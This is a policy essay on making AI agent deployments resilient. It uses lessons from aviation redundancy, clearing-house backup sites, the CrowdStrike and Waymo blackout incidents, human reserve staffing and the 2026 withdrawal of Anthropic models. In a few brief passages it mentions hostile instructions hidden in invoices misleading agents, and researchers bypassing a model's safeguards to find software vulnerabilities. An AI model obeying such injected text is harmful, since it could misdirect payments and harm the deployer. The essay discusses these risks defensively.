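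The Airbus A320 has two computers of one type and three of another that can control its pitch and roll. The two types come from different makers and use different processors. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and a second that monitors the first, and the two channels run separately written software. If the channels disagree, the computer disconnects and another takes over. If all the computers fail, the pilots can still move the rudder and the horizontal tail through mechanical linkages. The aircraft is much harder to fly this way, but the crew can keep control while they try to restore the computers.

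For the 777, Boeing instead put three different processors in each main flight computer but ran software from a single source on all of them. Boeing had considered using separate programming teams but dropped the idea, partly because the teams needed so many shared clarifications of the requirements that they were losing their independence. This fits the evidence from Knight and Leveson that separate teams make similar mistakes.

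A backup can also fail completely if it runs the same software as the system it backs up. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, the main and backup navigation units ran the same program, and the same calculation overflowed in both within a fraction of a second. The rocket was lost about 40 seconds after launch. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, a paper on safety-critical systems, distinguishes between avoiding faults through rigorous development and tolerating them through diversity. A deployer that buys access to a model has little influence over how its developer built it, so tolerating faults is more practical.

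### Second sites for clearing and payment systems

A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller in a trade and completes it if one of them defaults. UK rules inherited from the European Union require each clearing house to keep a second site that can carry on all its critical functions and faces different geographical risks, so that one flood or power cut is unlikely to stop both. The chapter *Operational Risks* adds that the second site of a securities depository, which records who owns shares and bonds, must have adequate staff.

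A US rule, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, requires the most important derivatives clearing houses to resume work within two hours, even after a disruption across a wide area. To make this possible, they must spread out their buildings, technology and staff. International principles set similar expectations for payment systems. In its *Financial Stability Standards for Securities Settlement Facilities* (2024), the Reserve Bank of Australia also expects operators to identify every potential single point of failure.

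Putting a backup site far from the main one does not protect against bad software or corrupted data. The second site often runs the same programs as the first and continuously copies its records, so an error can affect both within seconds. International guidance on cyber attacks therefore suggests that operators consider whether they could resume critical work on a technically different system. *Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs*, a paper from the clearing industry, discusses this option as a "non-similar system". An AI deployer that runs one model in two distant data centres meets the older standard of geographical separation, but both copies would still fail if the model were defective.

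### A checklist for AI agents

The nuclear, aviation and financial rules all depend on comparing a system with its fallback, part by part. The table below does this for AI agents.

| What to compare | Question for the deployer | Event that can defeat both if they share it |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Do both products use one base model, perhaps through a reseller? | A defect in the model, or an order to withdraw it |
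| Training data | Did the models learn from similar data, or one from the other's outputs? | A bias or false belief common to both |
| Host | Do both run in one cloud region or data centre? | A regional outage |
| Network | Do both use the same internet provider or gateway? | A routing fault |
| Identity and login | Do both sign in through one service, or with the same keys? | An expired certificate or a locked account |
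| Input channel | Do both read the same messages or documents? | Hostile instructions or a corrupted feed |
| Tools | Do both act through the same databases and interfaces? | A broken interface |
| Update schedule | Can one company or employee change both on the same day? | A faulty update or a wrong setting |

A deployer could work through the table with Preckshot's method. The deployer draws the system as a set of blocks, assumes that a shared block fails and sends out the most harmful output that is believable, and checks what still works. The deployer repeats this for each shared block. Nobody has to predict the exact fault, which is useful for language models because their faults are hard to list.

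The lower layers of the system are a sensible place to start requiring differences. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) describes AI systems as a stack of eleven layers, from hardware and power up to the agent itself. Xing and Lin expect failures to spread upwards more often than downwards, since each layer depends on those beneath it. For example, using a different model for the fallback doesn't help if neither the agent nor the fallback can log in.

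Regulators should be wary of turning the table into a score, because a fallback that differs from the agent on seven of the eight items still fails if the eighth is the login service and that service breaks. Oak Ridge National Laboratory drew on experience in nuclear power and other industries to recommend combinations of differences for reactor safety systems. Its report includes a way to calculate how much diversity a system has, but the NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it should not be the only basis for a decision. It would be safer to give credit separately for each cause of failure, which a rule based on beta factors could do.

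Few deployers can find out what a model learned from, so for training data a joint test is better evidence than the supplier's paperwork.

### A payments agent with a backup on the same cloud

Suppose a company uses an agent to read invoices and pay suppliers. Its fallback is a model from another developer, but the two systems are not fully independent because both run in the same cloud region, sign in through the same login service, read the same invoices and send payments through the same interface to the bank.

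The table compares this fallback with two alternatives, assuming 12 events in ten years that stop the agent or make it unsafe to use. The numbers are invented to show the method.

| Cause | Events in ten years | Second model, same cloud and login | Second model, other cloud and own login | Rule-based program, other cloud and own login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model defective or withdrawn | 3 | Works | Works | Works |
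| Cloud region fails | 4 | Fails | Works | Works |
| Login service fails | 2 | Fails | Works | Works |
| Interface to the bank fails | 2 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Hostile text in an invoice | 1 | Probably fails | Probably fails | Works |
| Events that defeat the fallback | 12 in total | 9 | 3 | 2 |

The company's current fallback would not help in nine of the 12 events. Moving the second model to another cloud and giving it its own login would cut this to three, without changing either model. Putting the same effort into finding a third model would gain the company nothing in this example if that model ran on the same cloud.

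None of these fallbacks works if the interface to the bank is lost. Staff then need another route, such as the bank's own website, with logins that work when the company's systems are down. The NRC similarly requires manual controls to connect downstream of the equipment that might fail.

### Why an agent and its fallback should not update together

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its software on customers' Windows computers, disabling millions of them. Many could not restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff often had to repair the crashed computers by hand, one at a time. A company whose backup computers ran the same software and were switched on that morning could lose them along with the main ones.

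Some customers had chosen to stay on an older version of CrowdStrike's software. That setting applied to the program but not to the small data files that defined what it looked for, so these customers received the faulty file at the same time as everyone else. CrowdStrike later began releasing the data files in stages and gave customers more control over the timing.

AI agents have a similar weakness. A deployer may keep the same model version and still receive a new safety filter, a changed instruction or an updated tool from the supplier. A rule requiring agents and fallbacks to update at different times should therefore cover everything that can change their behaviour, including settings that the deployer's own staff control.

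Suppose a supplier sends one update a month, and one in 50 contains a fault that would disable both the agent and its fallback. If both receive each update at once, the deployer should expect a joint failure about every four years. If the fallback waits a week, and someone notices 95% of these faults within that week, the expected interval rises to about 83 years. The delay helps only if someone notices the fault in time, which is much harder when the agent keeps running and acts wrongly than when it stops.

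Delaying a fallback's update is risky when the update closes a security hole, because attackers may find the fallback while it is still vulnerable. A reasonable rule would allow a delay of hours for urgent security patches and weeks for changes to a model's behaviour. The deployer can also block outside messages from reaching the fallback until it is needed. An old fallback may stop working with tools that have since changed, so someone has to test it with the current tools before each update reaches the agent.

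### A second agent or rule-based software

A second agent can do almost all of the first one's work, including handling requests in unfamiliar wording. But it may misread the same invoice or obey the same hostile instruction, and in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, using a different vendor did little to prevent joint failures.

A rule-based program can ignore the wording of an invoice, check the bank account against a list of approved suppliers and pay only amounts below a limit, so hostile text in the invoice cannot change what it does. But it must refuse or set aside whatever its rules do not cover, and it will keep applying an old tax rate until someone updates it. It can also depend on the agent in a way that is easy to miss. If the agent normally turns each invoice into a database entry, the program has no new entries to read once the agent stops.

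The earlier example allows a rough comparison if the program can handle 70% of payments and each of the 12 events counts equally. A second model on another cloud would keep 75% of the work going on average, because it handles everything in nine events. The program would keep 58% going, because it handles 70% of payments in ten events. Having both would keep 81% going.

The second model does better on average, but the program still works in the one event where both models fail. This could matter more than the average if the 70% includes wages and medical supplies. For low-stakes work, a second model on a separate cloud is probably enough. For essential services, there is a good case for requiring at least one fallback that does not use a language model, even if it covers only the most urgent tasks. Xing and Lin similarly list switching to simpler, more conservative policies among the techniques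 that agents need to handle unexpected stress.

### Weaker fallbacks, extra complexity and complacency

A fallback chosen for its differences may be worse at the job. Preckshot acknowledged that hiring a company with little experience of reactor protection may guarantee diversity but may also guarantee basic errors that an experienced company would avoid.

A fallback that makes more errors overall can still be a better choice than an identical copy of the agent, if it fails on fewer of the tasks the agent fails. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of tasks, and an identical copy fails on 90% of those, so both fail on 0.9% of all tasks. A different fallback might fail on 5% of all tasks but on only 30% of the ones the agent fails, so both would fail on 0.3%. But if the different fallback had to take over completely, it would make about 500 errors on a day with 10,000 tasks, where the agent would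 have made 100. Regulators therefore need a minimum standard for the fallback as well as a test of how much it differs from the agent. The NRC allows backup equipment of a lower grade than the safety system if it can do the necessary job in the conditions of the accident.

Complexity is harder to address because a fallback can cause the failure it is meant to prevent, as Workday's recovery system did through a stray connection in November 2026. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a late safety measure broke loose and blocked coolant, melting some of the fuel. Deployers can reduce this danger by limiting the connections between the agent and the fallback and by sending data in only one direction. A deployer that cannot explain how the two interact would probably do better with a simpler fallback.

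Every extra system also costs money to run and maintain. Xing and Lin suggest adaptive redundancy, which adds checks and spare systems when risk is high and removes them when it is low. This works for risks that build up gradually. It would have failed at Fukushima, where the plant had less than an hour's warning, and it suits cloud outages badly because they also come with little warning. Regulators could save more by limiting the requirement to important functions, which would exempt a restaurant's booking agent, for example. The NRC makes a similar distinction when it treats a chiller more leniently than a reactor's shutdown system.

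The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding backups can make an organisation less safe. One of his examples is the Fermi accident, in which an added part caused the failure. He also described how people do less when they believe that someone else is keeping watch, and how managers who feel protected take more risks. He was writing about security at nuclear sites, and his cases show how these effects can arise but not how often they do.

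Both human effects are plausible with AI agents. A clerk who knows a second model has checked a payment may approve it without reading it. Agreement between similar models can also hide a shared error, so Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement in an ambiguous or novel situation as a possible warning sign. It also recommends using human review and rule-based checks alongside other models.

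Sagan's critique is a stronger reason to control how organisations use fallbacks than to have none, since a deployer without a fallback loses the whole service whenever its agent fails. A deployer can make one named person responsible for each decision, however many systems have checked it. A regulator could also refuse to accept a fallback as a reason to raise an agent's spending limits or supervise it less until the deployer has tested the agent and fallback together.

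## Keeping enough skilled people to take over

People don't share an agent's model, cloud or software updates, so a human team can be the most independent fallback a deployer has. Its weakness is that it can be too small to help many agents at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, a fleet of driverless taxis sent more questions than the people answering them could handle, although most of the cars were working as designed.

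### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In unclear situations, a car sends a question to a remote assistant, who gives advice but does not steer. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes request a remote assistant's confirmation that it could cross, and wait for the answer.

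On Saturday 20 December, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when it affected about 130,000 customers. Waymo (2026) gave its own timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars cope without notable problems |
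| 3 pm | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the removal of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stop needing outside help. Waymo objects that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that only an expert review of each one could show whether the car really needed help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA (2026), the city's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car. (It also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis,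 which confuses stops with cars.)

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But according to SFCTA, at least three cars that stood waiting obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

Waymo's phone line for emergency services was overloaded too. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. In the end, the mayor contacted Waymo's leadership directly.

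Experts who spoke to Axios in the first days suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo blamed a backlog of questions from the cars. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue might have made things worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and a car at the back of a line cannot use its answer until the car in front moves, so the order in which assistants answered would have mattered. Waymo has not published the data that would settle this.

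The Voice of San Francisco reports that about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, served a fleet of more than 2,500 cars in several cities. If all 829 cars in the outage area had sent a question at the same moment, and each answer had taken one minute (an invented figure), 70 assistants would have needed about 12 minutes to answer them all, even if they had ignored every other city. By then, many of the first cars would have reached another dark junction. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders cannot do this calculation properly.

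### Fewer questions or more people

Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars request help less often. It can now mark a region as blacked out. Cars there no longer need to contact remote assistance about dark traffic lights, its director of product management explains in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Staff also get an automatic alert when questions about dark lights suddenly increase. On 20 December, Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes after requests surged, and such an alert could have let it act most of an hour sooner.

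*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes several ways to divide decisions between people and AI in critical infrastructure. In one, the system cannot act until a person approves. In another, which the paper recommends for crises, people set the goals and limits and the system works within them. Waymo in effect moved from the first towards the second, since one employee can now mark a map instead of giving hundreds of separate answers. Other deployers could do the same. For example, a bank whose agents have stopped might extend every payment deadline by a day, so that one decision removes thousands of urgent cases from the queue.

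Each such remedy covers only the event someone had in mind. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) recounts that on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, and others later stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. Crowds and heavy traffic caused the problem that time, and a blackout setting does nothing about those. Removing a human check also lets through any mistakes it used to catch. Waymo describes the confirmations as a precaution from its early days that no longer suited the size of its fleet, which is plausible, but it has not said how often an assistant's answer prevented an error.

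In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls on the federal government to make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both want additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. This makes sense because doubling a fleet doubles the number of cars that one blackout can affect, even if each car is as safe as before. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called a hearing on the blackout, said Waymo needed a workforce it could greatly expand in an emergency.

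### California's rules after the blackout

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. It had begun work on them before the blackout. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds and direct cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. The DMV can also now limit the size of a company's fleet. Previously, its only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke the company's permit.

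Companies must now report each "immobilization" and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. But the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) shows that the term covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away, on the spot or remotely. On 20 December, that would have been about 4% of the stops. A regulator who relied on these reports would miss nearly all the cars that waited for an answer and then drove on, which are the best sign of an overloaded human fallback. The utilities commission's count of stops over two minutes is more useful for detecting that overload.

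The legislature dealt with staffing separately, in SB 1246. The first version required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, and a later version required one for every five. For the 829 cars in the outage area alone, the first ratio would have required 277 workers and the second 166. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to the bill's "arbitrary prescriptions" and preferred performance-based standards. One defect of a fixed ratio is that a company whose cars seldom need help must hire as many people per car as one whose cars need it constantly.

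The final law, signed on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 July 2028, sets no ratio. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions its own planning identifies. It must also staff its operations so that remote workers can "immediately respond to all calls or incidents" for which someone requests their support.

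Read literally, the staffing duty is very strict, because every car might request help at once. In practice, a lot depends on what "immediately" means. The law sets no time limit in seconds and does not specify the event a company must plan for. Companies will probably comply partly by making their cars request help less often.

The staffing duty also lapses when a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control cuts off the cars. As far as staffing goes, this exemption is fair, because more assistants would not help if they could not reach the cars. But a large power cut can also disable mobile networks, as Axios says this one did, so the duty may not apply in the emergencies that worry critics most.

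Under the law, a court can impose fines of up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician or notify the city as required, and up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. The state instead enforces the remote staffing duty mainly through permits, which the DMV may not renew or expand unless the company certifies that it complies.

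SB 1246 also defines a fleetwide failure as one that arises from "shared software, communications, navigation, or a shared operational system" and immobilises a substantial number of a company's cars in one area. This is close to a legal definition of a common cause, but it leaves out external events. A company could argue that the December stoppage does not count because the power grid caused it, while the city could reply that all the cars were running the same software, which made them wait. A regulator who borrows the definition should explicitly include external events.

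The utilities commission has done less. In January 2026, Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current rulemaking should address. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which one commissioner proposed in September, has sections on permits, airports and vehicle design but none on the blackout or remote staffing.

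### How many people a deployer needs

Suppose a company's agents handle 6,000 cases an hour and pass 1% of them, or 60 an hour, to people. If each case takes ten minutes, one person can handle six an hour, so ten people are busy on average. A team of 14 looks generously staffed. It can handle 84 cases an hour, and if cases arrive at random, only about one in six has to wait, and the average wait across all cases is less than half a minute.

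| Share of cases that need a person | Cases an hour | Staff needed to keep up | Backlog after two hours with 14 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (an ordinary day) | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 2% | 120 | 20 | 72 |
| 5% | 300 | 50 | 432 |
| 100% (all agents fail) | 6,000 | 1,000 | 11,832 |

The team falls behind as soon as the share passes 1.4%. This can happen without any agent failing, if the agents become slightly less confident at the same time, as Waymo's cars did.

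If all the agents fail for two hours, 12,000 cases arrive and the team completes 168. Once the agents are working again, the team still has its usual 60 cases an hour, which leaves capacity for 24 more. At that rate, and without help from the agents, clearing the other 11,832 takes 493 hours, or about three weeks of work day and night. If the agents can run 10% above their normal rate, they clear almost all of the backlog in about 20 hours. A deployer should therefore find out whether its agents have spare capacity before it hires people to deal with a backlog. If the fault has left doubts about the agents' judgement, though, people may still have to clear the backlog themselves.

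No company will keep 1,000 people for such a day. But if only 5% of cases are critical, 50 people can just keep up with those while the rest wait, and 55 can keep the average wait for a critical case below a minute. Having 50 people on duty around the clock takes about 210 full-time employees at 40 hours a week, compared with about 59 for the original 14, before allowing for holidays and illness. Most deployers would want the additional people to be on call or doing other jobs in the same company.

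Someone or something also has to identify the critical 5%. If the agent normally sorts cases, the sorting stops when the agent fails, and urgent cases sit unseen among thousands of others. A telephone menu or a form with a few fixed questions can sort cases roughly. If its questions are set cautiously and it labels 10% of cases as urgent, the company needs 100 people instead of 50.

### Sizing rules from power grids and clearing houses

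Power grids have to keep supply and demand in balance from second to second, so operators hold spare generation that can replace a sudden loss. They usually hold enough to cover the largest single loss that is likely. In continental Europe, the fastest reserve is 3,000 megawatts, about the output of two very large reactors. US standards also require reserves at least as large as the most severe single contingency. A contingency is a single event, which can disable more than one power station. If two stations depend on one line, losing that line counts as one contingency even though both stations are lost.

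The rule fails when operators misjudge which power sources can be lost together. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in England. A large offshore wind farm and a gas-fired power station lost output, and many small generators disconnected because of their own protective settings. The total loss was almost 1,900 megawatts, but the reserve covered only about 1,000. Automatic equipment then cut off around a million customers to save the rest of the network.

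Clearing houses apply the same idea to their financial resources. International principles require each one to hold enough to survive the default of the member that would cause it the largest loss in extreme but plausible markets. Those that have especially complex business or are important in several countries must hold enough to survive the default of two. Both rules count a member together with its affiliates, because companies in one group tend to fail together.

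A sizing rule for AI agents could read as follows:

> If a deployer suddenly loses the largest group of agents that one event could disable or make dependent on human help, it must still be able to carry out every task on its protected list within the stated waiting times for as long as the loss is likely to last.

The phrase about human help is included because a rule that counted only broken cars would have required almost nothing in San Francisco. A deployer would apply the rule in five steps.

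1. Group the agents by each thing they share, such as a model, cloud region, login service or city.
2. Take the largest group, measured by the work it does in its busiest hour.
3. List the tasks that cannot wait, with a maximum waiting time for each.
4. Estimate how long each task takes a person when the agents and their tools are unavailable.
5. Calculate the staff needed, add a margin, and show where they will come from and how quickly.

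Suppose the company with 6,000 cases an hour also has a second set of agents that handles 2,000 cases an hour on a different model, and both sets sign in through the same login service. The largest group of cases that can fail together is then 8,000 an hour. If 5% of them are critical, people must handle 400 an hour. Without the software that normally finds the customer's records, each case takes 15 minutes instead of ten, so the company needs 100 people, twice the earlier figure.

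Under the rule, a deployer needs fewer skilled people if its agents share less. If the company divides its original 6,000 cases equally between two systems with nothing important in common, one event interrupts at most half of them, and at ten minutes a case, 25 people can cover the critical work instead of 50. Regulators should allow the smaller staff only if joint tests support it, because Bhardwaj and colleagues found that agents on different vendors' models still failed together very often.

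For most deployers, covering the largest group is probably enough. The clearing-house standard of covering the two largest would suit organisations such as a large payment company or a hospital network, where an unrelated second failure during a long outage could cause deaths or stop wages from being paid.

Deployers would have a reason to keep the protected list short, since every task on it costs money. A regulator could therefore set a minimum list for each sector. For robotaxis, it might include answering emergency services and moving any car that blocks them. For banks, it might include stopping fraud and releasing wages. Restaurant bookings and most marketing would not be on any list. Covering a short list reliably is better than promising to cover everything, but customers whose tasks are not on the list would still have to wait, and the deployer should tell them so.

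### Shared pools of staff

Deployers could reduce the cost by sharing a reserve. Suppose 20 companies each need 36 more people when their agents fail, which is 1% of the time for each company. Separate reserves would take 720 people in total. If the failures are independent, a shared pool of 72 people can cover two companies at once and is too small only about 0.1% of the time.

If all 20 companies use the same model and it fails, they need 720 people on the same afternoon, but the pool has only a tenth of that number. The pool was kept small on the assumption that the companies' agents would fail at different times. US nuclear companies can share stores of equipment because one flood rarely hits two plants, and electricity companies can lend each other repair crews because one storm rarely hits them all. A pool for AI agents should therefore recruit members that depend on different suppliers,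 limit how many rely on any one model or cloud, and agree in advance whom it helps first. Regulators could give a deployer credit only for the share of the pool it would receive if its main supplier failed.

Contractors can create the same problem even if no one calls them a pool. SB 1246 lets robotaxi companies use outside firms to deal with stranded cars, including tow-truck operators that also have agreements with the police or highway patrol. This is sensible in an ordinary week, but after an earthquake, several robotaxi companies and the police might all call the same trucks.

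Temporary staff also need logins, training and legal permission to do the work. At the March 2026 hearing on the blackout, one idea was for Waymo to get help with stalled cars from companies like DoorDash. A delivery driver could probably help with a stranded car, but could not decide on a loan or prescribe a drug. Pools are most useful for simple tasks, and deployers should expect to keep their own people for tasks that need judgement or a licence.

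### Whether people lose the skill

Having enough people is little use if they can no longer do the work. The best-known study of this problem in medicine, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), looked at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

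That is a drop of six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 10.5. If the cause was lost skill, the 19 doctors lost it remarkably fast, though each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so other explanations are possible. Patients in the earlier and later periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres were also busier in the later period, doing about 1,380 examinations, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. The result is a good reason to measure skill wherever agents take over, but it is too weak to show how much skill people lose or how quickly.

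People in aviation have worried about this for longer. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors, and that continuous use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as when the workload is low. This advice was not binding and set no minimum number of hours for manual flying. However, a binding US rule requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

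*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand flying was still fairly good, even though many seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that employees may lose the judgement needed for a task, such as knowing when to refuse a loan, while still being able to do the routine paperwork.

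A takeover also tends to come at a bad moment. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable instruments, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Sharma and Pursiainen argue more generally that stress and too much information impair human judgement in a crisis, and they call for substantial investment in simulation, exercises and operator experience.

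### Keeping people in practice

Regulators could require a minimum amount of manual work. In the office example, the 14 people on duty get plenty of practice, but only with the unusual 1% of cases that the agents pass on. They rarely see the routine cases that would flood in during an outage, and the reserve staff see none. If all 210 employees spent four hours a month on ordinary cases without AI, they would handle about 5,000 of the 4.4 million cases that arrive each month, using about as much staff time as five full-time jobs. This is a small expense next to employing the additional 150 people, so a company that already pays for a reserve has little excuse for not keeping it in practice.

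The number of hours is a guess, because nobody has established how much practice people need in most of these jobs. A regulator might start with a modest minimum and adjust it according to how accurately and quickly staff work without AI. Measuring this would also show when hours alone are not enough, since someone can spend four hours a month on easy cases and learn nothing.

Manual practice is harder to justify where the AI does the job better. A patient whose doctor works without a useful AI system may receive worse care so that future patients are safer in an outage. Practising on simulators or old cases with known answers avoids this. For scans and other still images, a doctor can record a judgement before seeing the AI's, which provides practice and an accuracy check but takes some extra time.

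Drills let staff practise switching from supervising agents to doing the agents' work. A useful drill removes the agents and their tools with little warning, gives staff a realistic mix of cases and makes them choose which to leave. It should include the people who would be on call at night. Drills take staff away from other work. A drill on a live service can also harm customers, so most drills should use copies of real cases.

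Written procedures are the cheapest of these measures and the easiest to neglect. When agents do all the work, the only up-to-date description of how to do it may be the agents' own instructions, which are stored in the system that has failed. Deployers could keep a short manual for each protected task, listing the current rules, phone numbers, the logins that still work in an outage and the decisions each employee may make alone. Someone should revise the manual whenever the agents' instructions change, and a member of the reserve who did not write it should try to complete a case using only the manual.

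## Switching to another model or supplier

On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, an American AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. Both were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners that used it to defend software. Customers worldwide lost access, in most cases until 1 July, even though neither model had broken down.

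### Who lost access and what they used instead

The order was an export control, a legal limit on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A log by IsDown (2026), a service that tracks outages, suggests that at most three and a half hours passed between the order's arrival and the public notice of the suspension.

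The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. This is the supplier's own assessment of an order against it, but deployers could plan for such an order without settling the dispute, since they lost the model either way.

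Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Claude Opus 4.8 became the obvious substitute. GitHub suspended Fable 5 in its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day but kept the other Claude models (GitHub, 2026). The software company Cosmic automatically rerouted its agents to Opus 4.8 (Spiro, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, 2026). But requests for Fable 5 at the web-hosting company Netlify were still failing the next morning (Pingoru, *AI Gateway*, 2026).

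These are software companies, so their experience is a limited guide to what would happen at a bank or a hospital. Fable 5 was also too new for many deployers to depend on it. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers a service that passes requests from applications to models from many developers. On that service, requests to Fable 5 had reached 22 for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. If the order had come a year after the release, far more work would have had to move at once.

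### Why extra copies do not help against a legal order

A legal order, like a defect in the model, affects every data centre where the model runs. Amazon's cloud service, which also sold Fable 5 and Mythos 5, announced that it was revoking access for all users in all regions, according to the notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). A deployer that had paid for a second region or a second cloud lost both copies for the same reason.

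Moving to a different model from the same supplier worked in June because the order was narrow, but other orders that year were broader. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that in February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March the Pentagon barred defence contractors from using them for government contracts. Switching to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, would not have helped those users.

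| Order | Same model, another cloud | Another model, same supplier | Another US supplier | Open-weight model on the deployer's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | Unavailable | Available | Available | Available |
| March 2026 ban for defence contractors | Unavailable | Unavailable | Available | Available |
| Imagined export order on all advanced US models, for a European deployer | Unavailable | Older models only | Older models only | Available |

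(An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run a copy.)

The last row is hypothetical, but in June two US suppliers were under restrictions from the US government. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (RANE, 2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would initially offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. This delayed a new product but took nothing away from existing users. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the administration has not published its framework for AI models and that it is unclear which models the framework covers, so deployers can't tell which substitutes carry the same legal risk.

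*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that the EU's most senior digital official asked Washington for guaranteed access to US chips and models and did not get it. Reiners thinks European fears of a deliberate shutdown are overblown, because the United States has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies. This is a good argument about motive, but European users lost access to Fable 5 in June even though nobody was trying to coerce them.

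### Failover, step by step

Suppose an airline's agent is rebooking 300 passengers after a cancelled flight, and its model becomes unavailable while the agent is working on passenger 181. To finish the job on another model, the airline has to detect the fault, transfer the task, adapt the instructions and tools, test the substitute and deal with whatever the first agent left half done.

A failed request can mean that the model has been withdrawn or that there is a brief outage, in which case the right response is to wait and try again. Software that can only retry will keep calling a model that no longer exists. The airline can set a limit, such as five failures in a minute, after which work moves to the substitute and stays there until someone decides otherwise. If work could return automatically, an unstable service could cause the task to switch repeatedly between the original model and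 the substitute.

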